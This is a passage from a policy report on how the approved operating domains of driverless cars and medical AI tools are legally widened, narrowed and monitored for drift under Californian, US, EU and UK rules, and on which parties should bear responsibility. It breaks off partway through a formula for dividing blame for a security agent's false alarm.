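Cars with driver assistance are closer to hospital software than to robotaxis, because their owners decide where to use them. The maker may also know less about what happened in a crash. As a rough indication, NHTSA expects companies to send new information after 9% of their five-day reports on Level 2 crashes, compared with 4% for automated driving crashes, where the vehicles tend to have more sensors and better recording.

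The distinction will matter more under the UN rules, which also cover Level 3 cars. These cars drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to a human in others. Private buyers will own many of them and decide where they go, but the makers will have to report when the cars leave their ODD.

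## How an approved domain is legally widened or narrowed

When surveillance shows that a domain no longer fits, someone has to change its written definition. A maker can apply to widen it, or a regulator can order the maker to narrow it. California's rules for driverless cars provide for both. The FDA also lets makers of medical devices request advance approval for certain later changes.

### Applying for a wider domain

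California's DMV approved its current rules for driverless services on 28 April 2026, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Section 228.12 of the rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, lists seven changes that a maker cannot put into service until the DMV has approved an amended application:

- a different level of automation
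- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as snow, that the permit names
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The basic duty is older than these rules. The September 2024 version of the *California Code of Regulations* on Justia, a legal information site, already required an amended application before certain changes.

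A company that wants to widen its cars' approved domain, for example by adding freeways to city streets, first tests the cars under a separate testing permit. Most light vehicles must drive at least 25,000 miles autonomously on public roads throughout the intended domain, which is half the minimum for a first permit. Heavy lorries need 250,000 miles and low-speed vehicles need 10,000.

The company then pays $3,275 and submits a description of its updated safety case, which must cover equipment faults, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, AI safety, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation. The company also names any conditions its cars cannot handle reliably, explains how the cars react to them, and certifies that the cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain.

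The DMV has 30 business days to tell the company if the application is incomplete. Once the application is complete, the DMV has another 30 business days to point out deficiencies, so the company may not learn of a deficiency for about 12 weeks. The DMV must approve the application if it is satisfied, based on the evidence, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury.

A large company can meet the mileage requirement quickly. A hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would cover the 25,000 miles in two and a half days. If a particular failure never occurred in that distance, the company could be 95% confident only that it happens less often than about once every 8,300 miles. At the rate assumed earlier, one closed lane every 10,000 miles, the fleet would encounter two or three during the test. The argument about rare conditions therefore depends almost entirely on the safety case.

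San Francisco's transport agency, police department and fire department warned in joint comments that the draft rules set no thresholds for a safety case to meet, which could make the safety case "ineffectual in actual practice" (SFMTA, 2025). The final rules set none either. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so the department asks manufacturers to set out the standards and methods they used. That is a good reason not to prescribe one method, but a regulator can set a maximum failure rate without prescribing how to achieve it.

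The application also relies on the maker knowing its cars' limits. The rules give construction zones as an example of a condition to declare, but a company that believes its cars can handle them has no reason to declare them. Waymo's 2025 statement left out construction zones, and a company with the same belief could leave them out again.

### Ordering a narrower domain

Section 228.22 lets the DMV restrict a permit without suspending it. The DMV can reduce the number of cars, narrow the ODD by area, road type or weather, shorten operating hours, or require a test driver in each car. SFMTA welcomed this power because some problems require action but do not justify taking a whole service off the road.

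The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice of a restriction. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately, and a request for a hearing does not delay the order. The DMV used the phrase "imminent hazard" in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

To get a restriction lifted, a manufacturer submits data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The DMV clarified this process after manufacturers complained that the way back into service was unclear. The rules set no minimum mileage for lifting a restriction, so a manufacturer could in principle regain permission to operate on a type of road with less evidence than it needed to get that permission originally. The DMV can prevent this by asking for more data, but it has to decide how much is enough while the manufacturer is losing business.

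The DMV can also immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. It refused a request to drop this power, but said it would consider how serious the defect was and talk to the manufacturer before acting. Automatic suspension would give manufacturers a reason to delay declaring a defect.

An approved domain can be narrowed much more quickly in an emergency. Since July 2026, makers of light driverless vehicles have had to certify that they can direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message from an emergency official. The draft rules would have kept the cars away until the official's agency cleared the area. SFMTA objected that this would burden dispatchers, and the final rules let the official set a duration instead.

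Makers can also narrow their service voluntarily. A permit allows a company to drive on freeways but does not require it to, so Waymo needed no amended permit to restrict its freeway driving in May. The rule on hours is slightly odd because it covers any modification, including shorter hours, even though a company could presumably keep its cars parked during the hours it wants to drop.

### Permission in advance

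A US device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker agree on some of these changes with the FDA beforehand. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, describes the three parts of a PCCP: the planned modifications, a protocol with acceptance criteria set in advance, and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

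The FDA has no authority in Aberdeen, but the trouble there with Mia, the mammography AI, can illustrate how a plan could work. The planned change might be "reset the recall threshold when a clinic's scanner software changes". The protocol might require the maker to choose the threshold on 5,000 local screenings, test it on another 5,000, and use it only if the AI recalls no more than 9% of women and finds at least as many cancers as the first human reader. The impact assessment would weigh missed cancers against unnecessary recalls. Under this plan, the Aberdeen researchers' thresholds would have failed because they gave a recall rate of 13%. The maker would have had to improve the model or keep it out of use.

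The FDA's guidance requires planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, and the agency generally expects the approved patients and conditions to stay the same too. A plan for software that moves X-rays of suspected collapsed lungs up a radiologist's queue could therefore add a new model of X-ray machine, but could not turn the software into a tool for sending patients home without a radiologist's reading. A maker generally needs a new submission to go beyond its plan or change it.

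### A plan in use

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under a PCCP to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The research team includes staff of IMVARIA, which makes the program. The version the FDA authorised in 2024 uses only CT scans. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses the original version.

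The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. The data also had to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points in either measure. IMVARIA ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original trial, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
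| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. On net, it found three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms, but these differences could be due to chance. The test gives good evidence that the update did little harm, but only weak evidence that it helped. Each version found only about 12% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good, so neither was much use for them.

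With a 10-point margin, a slightly worse version could also have passed. One small drop in performance may be tolerable, but several could add up if a maker compared each version only with the one before. IMVARIA compared version 2 with the version the FDA had authorised, and future updates should keep that baseline.

Reusing the same patients made the comparison efficient, because any difference in results had to come from the software. But a maker that tests many updates on one set of patients may gradually select versions that happen to suit those patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's PCCP guidance calls for test data to be sequestered, meaning kept away from development. IMVARIA kept the trial patients' data out of training, but it already knew how version 1 had performed on them.

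*When evaluation becomes intervention* also notes that the guidance sets no thresholds for validating a language model used to judge other models' answers. Some developers use such judges, whose scores can determine which update they release. The paper proposes that makers should document an independent clinical evaluation of any change that a judge selects, which seems sensible because an update could otherwise score well without helping patients.

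Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. These figures don't show how many makers have used their plans or how demanding the plans are.

### Device changes in Europe

The EU's 2017 device regulation has no general equivalent of a PCCP. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, and it decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For most diagnostic software, the certificate covers the maker's quality system and a range of devices, and the notified body must approve substantial changes to either. The EU AI Act is closer to the American approach, since changes that the provider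 planned at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Devices certified under the EU's older directives face a stricter rule. They can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, but only if their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national regulators, treats a changed algorithm or a wider purpose as significant, but not a minor bug fix or a narrower purpose.

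Retraining an older product that has started to drift could end its maker's right to sell it under the old certificate, so the maker has a reason to narrow the product's purpose or leave the product unchanged. The guidance exempts corrections that a national authority has accepted, but the exemption helps only if someone has already recognised the problem.

### Tracing what a change affects

Whatever the legal route, engineers have to work out which of their old evidence still applies. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a method for this called change impact analysis. Engineers record each condition in the domain and link it to the hazards and safety requirements that depend on it. When a condition changes, software follows these links and lists what needs to be reviewed again.

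Suppose a robotaxi maker raises its cars' top speed from 45 to 60 mph. One hazard linked to speed is hitting a stationary vehicle, and the matching requirement is that the car must recognise the vehicle in time to stop. The braking distance is

v² / 2a

where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the distance rises from about 40 metres to about 72. Tests in which the car recognised an obstacle 50 metres away were adequate before the change but are not adequate after it. Tests of how the car unlocks its doors when parked are unaffected.

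This 15 mph increase would need no application in California if everything else stayed the same, because only increases of more than 15 mph require one. The rule measures the increase from the approved speed, so a maker cannot avoid review by repeatedly adding 15 mph. Even so, a 15 mph increase adds far more to the braking distance at high speeds than at low ones. Engineers should therefore use the links to decide what to retest, whether or not the law requires an application.

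The method can also compare two domains. A robot approved for a warehouse might be needed on a public road, where it would meet pedestrians instead of warehouse staff. Fraunhofer IESE classes both groups of people as "humans at risk", so engineers can find the requirements that already protect people and check whether they are strict enough for the road. The institute has tried the method in projects with industrial customers. However, it also sells help with using the method, and it gives no figures for the work saved or the links missed.

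California's rules for heavy lorries also allow evidence from elsewhere. A maker that wants a wider domain can drive up to 200,000 of its 250,000 test miles in other states if the conditions there are the same or "comparable". The California DMV considers road type, speed, climate, signs and markings, among other things. These criteria are sensible, but two places can match on all of them and still differ in a way that affects a learned model's performance.

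Tracing has the same weakness because it finds only recorded links, and nobody in Aberdeen had recorded the scanner's software version as a condition. After a failure with an unlisted cause, the maker should fix the fault and also add the missing condition and its links.

The German railway specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in 2025, sets out a life cycle for an ODD. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, connect this life cycle to drift. They point out that if drift requires retraining, engineers must also manage a change to the ODD, which is slow and costly. The railways do not yet use AI for safety-critical functions, so this is a forecast rather than a report on real approvals.

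Their example of an ODD is for a model that looks for welding defects in photographs. It limits the brightness of the image, the rotation of the part to 30 degrees either way, and its displacement to 5 millimetres. If a new mounting started turning parts by 35 degrees, the factory could retrain the model and widen the limit, but adjusting the mounting would probably be cheaper. An operator that controls its surroundings can sometimes bring them back inside the domain, but a robotaxi company cannot do this with a city's streets.

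### When the world changes but the definition does not

Roughly speaking, US medical device law covers changes to the product but not changes in the world around it. Under California's rules for cars, by contrast, all seven triggers for an application concern the permit's terms, so a software release that leaves those terms unchanged needs no application. That would include a release like the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault.

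| What changes | Driverless cars in California | Medical devices under the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| The maker widens the written domain | Amended application | New submission, unless a PCCP covers the change |
| The maker changes the software but not the domain | Usually no application | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a PCCP covers it |
| The world changes but the domain and software do not | No application, but a duty to update for new laws and changed roads | No submission |

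The duty in the last row comes from section 228.08. A maker must certify that it will provide updates by the date a new traffic law takes effect, and that it has a process for continually updating its maps as roads change. A privately owned car must not drive itself until it has the latest validated update. The duty directly covers new laws that make a previously correct manoeuvre illegal, but it is much less useful for changes that no law or map records, such as a new design of barrier. The DMV does not approve individual updates.

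A permit to test vehicles lasts two years, but a deployment permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. Deployment permits therefore have no renewal at which someone must check whether the original evidence is still good. However, the DMV receives quarterly reports of miles driven and of driverless cars that became stuck, and it can ask for more information after an incident.

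The draft rules came closer to covering changes in the world. They would have required makers to send the California DMV a revised safety case within 10 business days of modifying it. A maker that keeps its safety case up to date would revise it when new evidence weakened the argument, even if the cars and the permit had not changed. The DMV dropped this requirement after commenters said they could not tell which changes were "material" and that reporting every change would be a burden. A clearer definition might have solved the first problem, for example by including only changes that weaken a stated safety claim.

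When a repair needs permission, doing nothing is the easiest course legally, even if it is the most dangerous one. If a hospital's scanner changes and its diagnostic tool becomes less accurate, the hospital can keep using the tool without filing anything, but a maker that wants to retrain the tool may need a new regulatory submission.

A PCCP reduces this problem by making the repair quicker, but the maker can use it only after learning that the scanner has changed and deciding to act. Testing under the plan may not reveal the change either. Fibresolve's 300 patients came from a collection of studies that ran from 2005 to 2018. Their data are suitable for comparing two versions of the software, but not for checking whether either version works as well on patients and scanners in 2026.

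### Fast updates or prior review

The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, an industry group, asked the DMV to let companies update their ODDs by giving notice instead of applying for a new permit. The DMV still requires an application but lets companies submit it online. It also dropped a proposed eighth trigger because that trigger could delay quick software updates, such as one that helps emergency crews disengage the driving system.

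For medical devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that a fixed approval suits AI badly because it assumes the product won't change, while makers can improve AI with new data. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues add that improvements could take years to reach patients under the older system. Their own update brought only a small and uncertain gain, so delaying it would have done patients little harm, but delaying an urgent correction could do more.

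Wayve, which develops driving systems, told the DMV that newer systems rely on general-purpose AI instead of detailed maps and can adapt to new places with little preparation. If so, a rule that requires an application for every new area may become a poor guide to risk. But a car that can drive in an unfamiliar city may not do so safely, and a review lets the regulator ask for evidence before passengers and pedestrians are put at risk.

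Reviewing an update before release can allow more dangerous events than it prevents if the update fixes a known fault. Suppose a fleet illegally passes three stopped school buses a week, and an update would prevent this. During a 12-week review, the fleet would make 36 more illegal passes. Suppose also that one update in ten introduces a new fault, which causes five dangerous events a week for eight weeks before someone finds it. Even a perfect review would then prevent an average of only four events per update. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a regulator might let makers repair known faults without waiting for approval.

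When a maker asks to widen a domain, waiting for a review does not prolong a known fault, because the cars can keep driving on the roads they already serve. The maker also has the least experience with the new roads, so a review is more likely to find problems there. But if the cars would be safer than human drivers on the new roads, waiting delays that safety benefit.

A maker can also narrow its service while it prepares a repair, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove into floodwater. This prevents most of the harm that a delay would cause and leaves time for proper testing, though some trips are lost. It works only if the maker can identify the dangerous conditions in advance.

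Requiring a full application for every routine software release would be slow, and an official reading a description of the safety case might still miss a fault. Running a fixed set of tests before each release would be faster. A test that checked whether a Waymo car stayed behind a stopped school bus would probably have caught the August 2025 fault before the software reached the fleet.

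## Who must act when conditions change

A robotaxi company usually controls its whole system, but several organisations may each control part of a hospital's AI system. Suppose a hospital uses an approved AI tool that moves brain scans with suspected bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue. The hospital then replaces its CT scanner. The new images look fine to the radiologists, but the tool now catches 80% of bleeds instead of 90%. If the hospital scans 100 patients with bleeds a year, the tool misses 20 instead of 10. One of the ten additional patients it misses waits four hours and suffers permanent brain damage.

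Somebody had to notice the change, decide that the tool's approved definition no longer held, and stop or limit its use in the meantime. Somebody also has to pay for the harm and for new tests. Five parties could do some of this work:

| Party | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI maker | Which scanners it tested the tool on | Change the model, the threshold or the intended use |
| Hospital | When the new scanner arrived, and what the patients turned out to have | Choose the scanner, switch off the tool, tell the others |
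| Radiologist | Individual scans that the tool got wrong | Disregard the tool for one patient, complain |
| Regulator | Reports from many hospitals | Order a correction or a recall |
| Scanner vendor | How the new scanner processes images | Announce changes in advance, supply sample images |

With a driverless car, one company often fills the first two roles, and the passenger has little to do. A road authority that closes a lane or redesigns a junction changes the operating conditions, as the scanner vendor does in the earlier example.

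### Noticing the change

The hospital knows about the new scanner on the day it arrives, but does not know that the tool now performs worse. As calculated earlier, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 69 confirmed cases, which this hospital would need more than eight months to collect. If someone told the AI maker about the scanner, the maker could say at once whether it had tested the tool on that scanner.

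The EU AI Act divides this task between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic tools, to monitor them after release. Article 3(25) defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out whether the system needs correcting.

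Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and to pass relevant information to the provider. Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must also ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital that chooses its own scanner has much control over the tool's input, so this duty seems to apply when it buys one.

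Each side needs information from the other to do this well. One sentence in the instructions, such as "Tell us before you change the scanner or its software", would connect the two duties. Without it, a hospital could follow the instructions exactly without noticing a problem.

Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the system's logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months is enough for a tool that detects brain bleeds, because doctors usually confirm these within days. A breast screening service would need to keep its logs for years, because some cancers the tool misses take that long to appear.

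The scanner vendor has no clear duty under the Act. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and companies that supply components for the AI system, but a scanner that the hospital bought separately is probably not such a component. The hospital could fill this gap by requiring the vendor to announce software changes as a term of the scanner's purchase contract.

None of these duties binds anyone yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI in regulated products, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates. The deadlines were moved because technical standards were late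 and national authorities were slow to set up their procedures, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

The amendments also let the European Commission relax some duties for medical devices where device law already gives equal protection. Article 2(13) limits this power to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use it to remove the hospital's duties under Article 26. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to cars, and these do not include Article 26 or Article 72.

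### Britain's continuing duty

Britain assigns this responsibility more clearly for cars. Under section 6 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. The transport secretary must set requirements that give this entity general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. To pass, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, with nobody watching the road, in the locations and circumstances specified in its authorisation. The responsibility lasts throughout the vehicle's operational life, according to the Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*.

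The entity has this responsibility no matter who caused the change. If a council redesigns a junction, the entity has to find out whether its cars can still handle it. In California, by contrast, a change in the world does not by itself require a new application.

Section 12 also provides for licensed operators, who would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with no human in charge. Section 38 requires the government to monitor the performance of authorised vehicles and publish its conclusions every year. Under section 40, the government can require police forces, councils and highway bodies to report incidents they learn about in their normal work. This could give them the reporting channel that American road crews and school districts lack.

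Road authorities may also start warning of changes in advance. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* lists obligations to provide traffic authority information among the first parts of the Act to take effect. If that information covers planned lane closures and arrives in time, a car would not have to detect each closure from its cones.

Most of these arrangements had not taken effect by June 2026, because Part 1 of the Act, which contains the duties in sections 6 to 40, was not in force. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the Department for Transport opened a consultation on a draft that month (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). One draft principle is that a vehicle should keep within the limits of its authorisation.

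### What hospitals manage to check

American hospitals have no general duty to test their AI tools for drift, although makers such as Epic recommend local validation. A study in *Health Affairs* found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Roughly a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using predictive models without checking their accuracy locally.

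Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals were more likely to evaluate the models they used if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or had built their own models. Nearly four in five hospitals used models from the company that supplied their electronic records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals checked models for billing and outpatient follow-up less often than models that predict risks to inpatients. The researchers suggested that hospitals may wrongly regard administrative tools as less risky.

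More recent figures look better. In a 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after introducing them. Part of the improvement comes from counting hospitals that checked only a few models. In the same survey, 71% of the hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy.

The same survey shows that responsibility can be unclear even within one organisation. Three quarters of the hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. About 18% did not know whether anyone evaluated or monitored the models after they were introduced, although the survey was addressed to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

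These figures cover models built into patient records, so they are only an indirect guide to tools that read scans. They also do not show when a hospital did its checks, so a hospital that tested a tool in 2023 and replaced its scanner in 2025 would still count as having evaluated the tool.

A small hospital has too few cases to detect a decline, even if the law requires it to monitor for one. It can still record when its scanner changes and send its results to an organization that combines them with other hospitals' results. The maker is the obvious choice because it already supplies other hospitals, but a health service or regulator could also do this and would have less reason to play down bad results.

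### Deciding that the definition no longer holds

Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, the provider specifies an AI system's intended purpose. A hospital may conclude that an AI tool does not suit its new scanner, but it cannot change the intended purpose for other hospitals, and those with the same scanner may never hear about the problem. The provider can change it for everyone, but it loses sales if it excludes a popular scanner, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence.

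US law gives doctors a good deal of freedom to use a device for a purpose or patient outside its authorised intended use, which is called off-label use. Under Title 21, section 396 of the US Code, the FDA's powers do not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. A radiologist could therefore run a tool authorised for adults on a teenager's scan if it seemed likely to help. The maker, however, may not promote off-label use.

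This freedom is justified because makers often do not study rare conditions or small groups of patients, and a doctor who knows the patient may have better information than the label. But these reasons apply only when a doctor has made a choice. When a hospital connects an untested scanner to a tool that automatically processes every image, no doctor has weighed the risk for each patient, and the radiologist may not know that the tool is working outside its stated conditions.

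European hospitals have less freedom, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If they try to repair the tool themselves, they may also become its provider, with all the provider's duties, because Article 25(1)(b) gives that status to a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change *to an AI system* that the original assessment did not foresee, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

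Replacing the scanner probably does not count as a substantial modification, because it changes the tool's surroundings. Changing the tool's threshold to suit the new scanner might count, if the maker had not planned for it. A hospital that corrects the threshold could therefore take on far heavier duties than one that leaves the tool as it is. Makers can prevent this by including local threshold changes in the original assessment, with instructions for testing them.

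If the hospital becomes the provider, the original maker is no longer the provider of the modified system but must still help the hospital. Article 25(2) now lists the help required, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A hospital would benefit from the same information before buying a new scanner, while it could still choose a different one.

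One rule in the Act, Article 27, does require some deployers to keep a written description of a system's use up to date. Public bodies and certain companies must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, and describe how they will use it, how often, and which groups it is likely to affect. The duty covers most of the systems in Annex III but not medical devices, for which a similar list of scanners, patients and working routines would be very useful.

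In Britain, the government will decide whether a self-driving car's operating domain must change. Section 8 of the Automated Vehicles Act lets the transport secretary vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test in every location and circumstance it is authorised for. Under section 9(3), the transport secretary can vary an authorisation only if the new version could be granted as a new authorisation, so a company could not keep a doubtful domain just because it was narrower than the previous one.

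### Stopping or limiting use in the meantime

The hospital can usually act fastest, as the University of Michigan did when it turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Article 26(5) of the AI Act will require a deployer, such as a hospital, to suspend use of a system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.

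Suspending a tool is not always the safest choice, however. The tool in the example still moves 80 of the 100 patients with bleeding up the queue, whereas all 100 would wait their turn if the hospital switched it off. The hospital might do better to keep the tool running and have a radiologist look at every unflagged scan from the new scanner within an hour. The same argument would not have justified using Mia in Aberdeen at its original threshold. The Act takes its idea of risk from EU product safety law, where the test is whether a danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. That leaves some room for judgement, but a cautious hospital may well read "suspend" literally.

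A radiologist can disregard the tool for one patient but usually cannot switch it off for the whole department. One person also cannot easily see that misses have risen from 10 to 20 a year, especially if six colleagues share the work. Radiologists should report suspicious cases, but it is unfair to rely on them to detect the decline.

For cars, section 8(3) of the British Act lets the transport secretary act on suspicion alone, by suspending an authorisation or temporarily varying it while investigating whether there are grounds for a lasting change. The measure must end when the investigation does, unless the investigation confirms those grounds. This could be costly for a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong, so the Act provides a right of appeal. But the alternative is to leave cars on the road until the evidence is complete, which for rare events could take millions of miles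 of driving.

Under section 47, the Act also protects people who sit in a self-driving car and could take over. They are not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. They lose this protection if the car signals them to take control and they fail to do so in time. If the system is running outside its authorised conditions, they can lose it only if they tampered with the car to make this happen or knew that someone else had. If the government has narrowed the authorisation and they could not reasonably have known, they keep their protection under section 51.

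This allocation is sensible because a company can prevent its system from starting on the wrong road, whereas a driver may have no way of knowing what the authorisation allows. Tesla took the opposite view of Autosteer, although the British rule would not cover Autosteer because a driver must supervise it.

### Paying for the harm and the new tests

From 9 December 2026, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets new compensation rules for products placed on the EU market. Software counts as a product under these rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that its maker was careless.

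Makers used to have a strong defence if a product became defective only after they had sold it. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, while the product is still within the maker's control. Under Article 4(5), the ability to supply updates counts as control. Most makers of AI tools have that ability for as long as a hospital uses the product.

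The patient who suffered brain damage could argue that the tool was defective because it missed bleeds on the new scanner. Article 7(2)(d) requires courts to consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products used with it, and any maker can foresee that hospitals replace scanners. The maker might reply that its instructions named the scanners it had tested and that the hospital bought a different one. This argument is serious because instructions also count under Article 7. But a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, according to recital 31 in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024).

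The patient would struggle to prove what the maker tested. Under Article 9, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the patient presents a plausible case. Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity still makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut this presumption.

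The hospital may also have been at fault, for instance by telling nobody about the scanner. Article 13 prevents the maker from using the hospital's fault to reduce what it owes the patient. The maker could then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The scanner vendor is probably not liable, because its scanner produced good images and was not defective.

This arrangement is much better for the patient, who does not have to work out which of three organisations was most to blame, but the maker may have to pay for a decision that the hospital made. The maker's best protection is to find out about scanner changes early, so the directive gives it a reason to do the monitoring that the AI Act will not require until 2028.

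The directive does not cover a tool that was on the market before 9 December 2026, unless the tool later changes so much that it counts as a new product. Under recital 40, a large update or an AI system's own continued learning can change a tool that much. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury and certain losses of property or data. A hospital cannot claim the cost of retesting its tool, so the hospital and the maker have to agree on who pays.

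Britain's Act deals more directly with inconvenience. Under section 35, the government can order a company to put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance that road users suffer because its car broke a traffic rule. "Road users" includes bodies with legal duties for the roads, so a highway authority might receive compensation if a car entered a closed lane and stopped the authority's work. The company avoids an order if a licensed operator's failure was the whole cause of the offence, but it can still have to pay if the operator was only mostly to blame. Insurers will need time-stamped data showing whether the car was driving itself, according to a government statement published by the UK Parliament.

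### Knowledge, control or profit

People usually argue that responsibility belongs to whoever knows about the problem, whoever can act on it, or whoever profits from the product. In the scanner example, these are different parties.

The duty to notice a change is better assigned to whoever could most easily detect it than to whoever already knows about it. Knowledge does matter, because a duty achieves little if the person who has it cannot see when to act, and the hospital knows about the new scanner. But a duty that depends on actual knowledge gives the hospital a reason not to measure the tool's accuracy, since it then has nothing to report. The Aberdeen researchers found the scanner's software version in the image files, which an AI tool receives every day. The tool's maker could program it to read that field and raise an alarm when the scanner is unfamiliar. Much of the duty to notice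 would therefore move from the hospital to the maker.

The argument for assigning responsibility by control is that nobody should have to answer for something they cannot change. This works well for robotaxis, but in the hospital control is divided. The hospital can switch the tool off but cannot retrain it, the maker can retrain it but did not choose the scanner, and the scanner vendor can alter every image without knowing which AI tools will read them. Formal control can also be mistaken for real control. The radiologist signs the report and in theory makes the final decision, but has the least power to prevent the eleventh to twentieth misses.

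The argument from profit is that those who gain from a product should bear its costs, or they will sell or use it too widely. The maker can also spread a cost over its customers. Suppose 200 hospitals use the tool, each replaces its scanner every ten years, and each new test costs €10,000. The maker could pay for the roughly 20 tests a year by adding €1,000 to each hospital's annual fee. A hospital that paid for its own test would owe €10,000 in the same year it bought a scanner, and might be tempted to skip the test.

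But profit is a poor guide to who should notice the problem. The scanner vendor may have earned the most from the change, but making it responsible for every AI tool that might read its images would discourage it from improving its scanners. And if the AI tool's maker always pays for new tests, the hospital has no reason to prefer a scanner on which the tool already works.

Each argument is most convincing for a different task. Whoever can most easily detect a change should be responsible for noticing it, so the maker should track the type of scanner and the hospital should track the diagnoses. Whoever can act at once should have the power to stop use of the system. Profit is a reasonable basis for dividing the costs. None of the three arguments settles who should decide that a definition no longer holds, because the maker and the hospital both have knowledge and control but also a stake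 in the answer. This conflict of interest is the best reason to give a regulator the final decision, even though it usually learns of the problem last.

### Dividing blame for a false alarm

Sometimes several parties fail at once. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility in such cases for AI agents that defend computer networks. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving. An organisation declares which assets its agent may act on, when, how and with what data.

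In one scenario, staff are carrying out an approved data transfer that renames a large number of files on an important server. An agent mistakes this for ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, and often renames many files as it does so. The agent cuts the server off from the network, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that the software needs, shutting down a service that customers were using.

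Kang and colleagues trace the false alarm to three parties. The deployer had not told the agent about the planned transfer. The supplier had not dealt with the detector's sensitivity to changes in its input data. The infrastructure provider fell short in delivering logs good enough to serve as evidence. The scenario and its results are invented.

They also give a formula for how strongly the deployer should have to answer for the action:

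L = αO + β(1 − P) + γH

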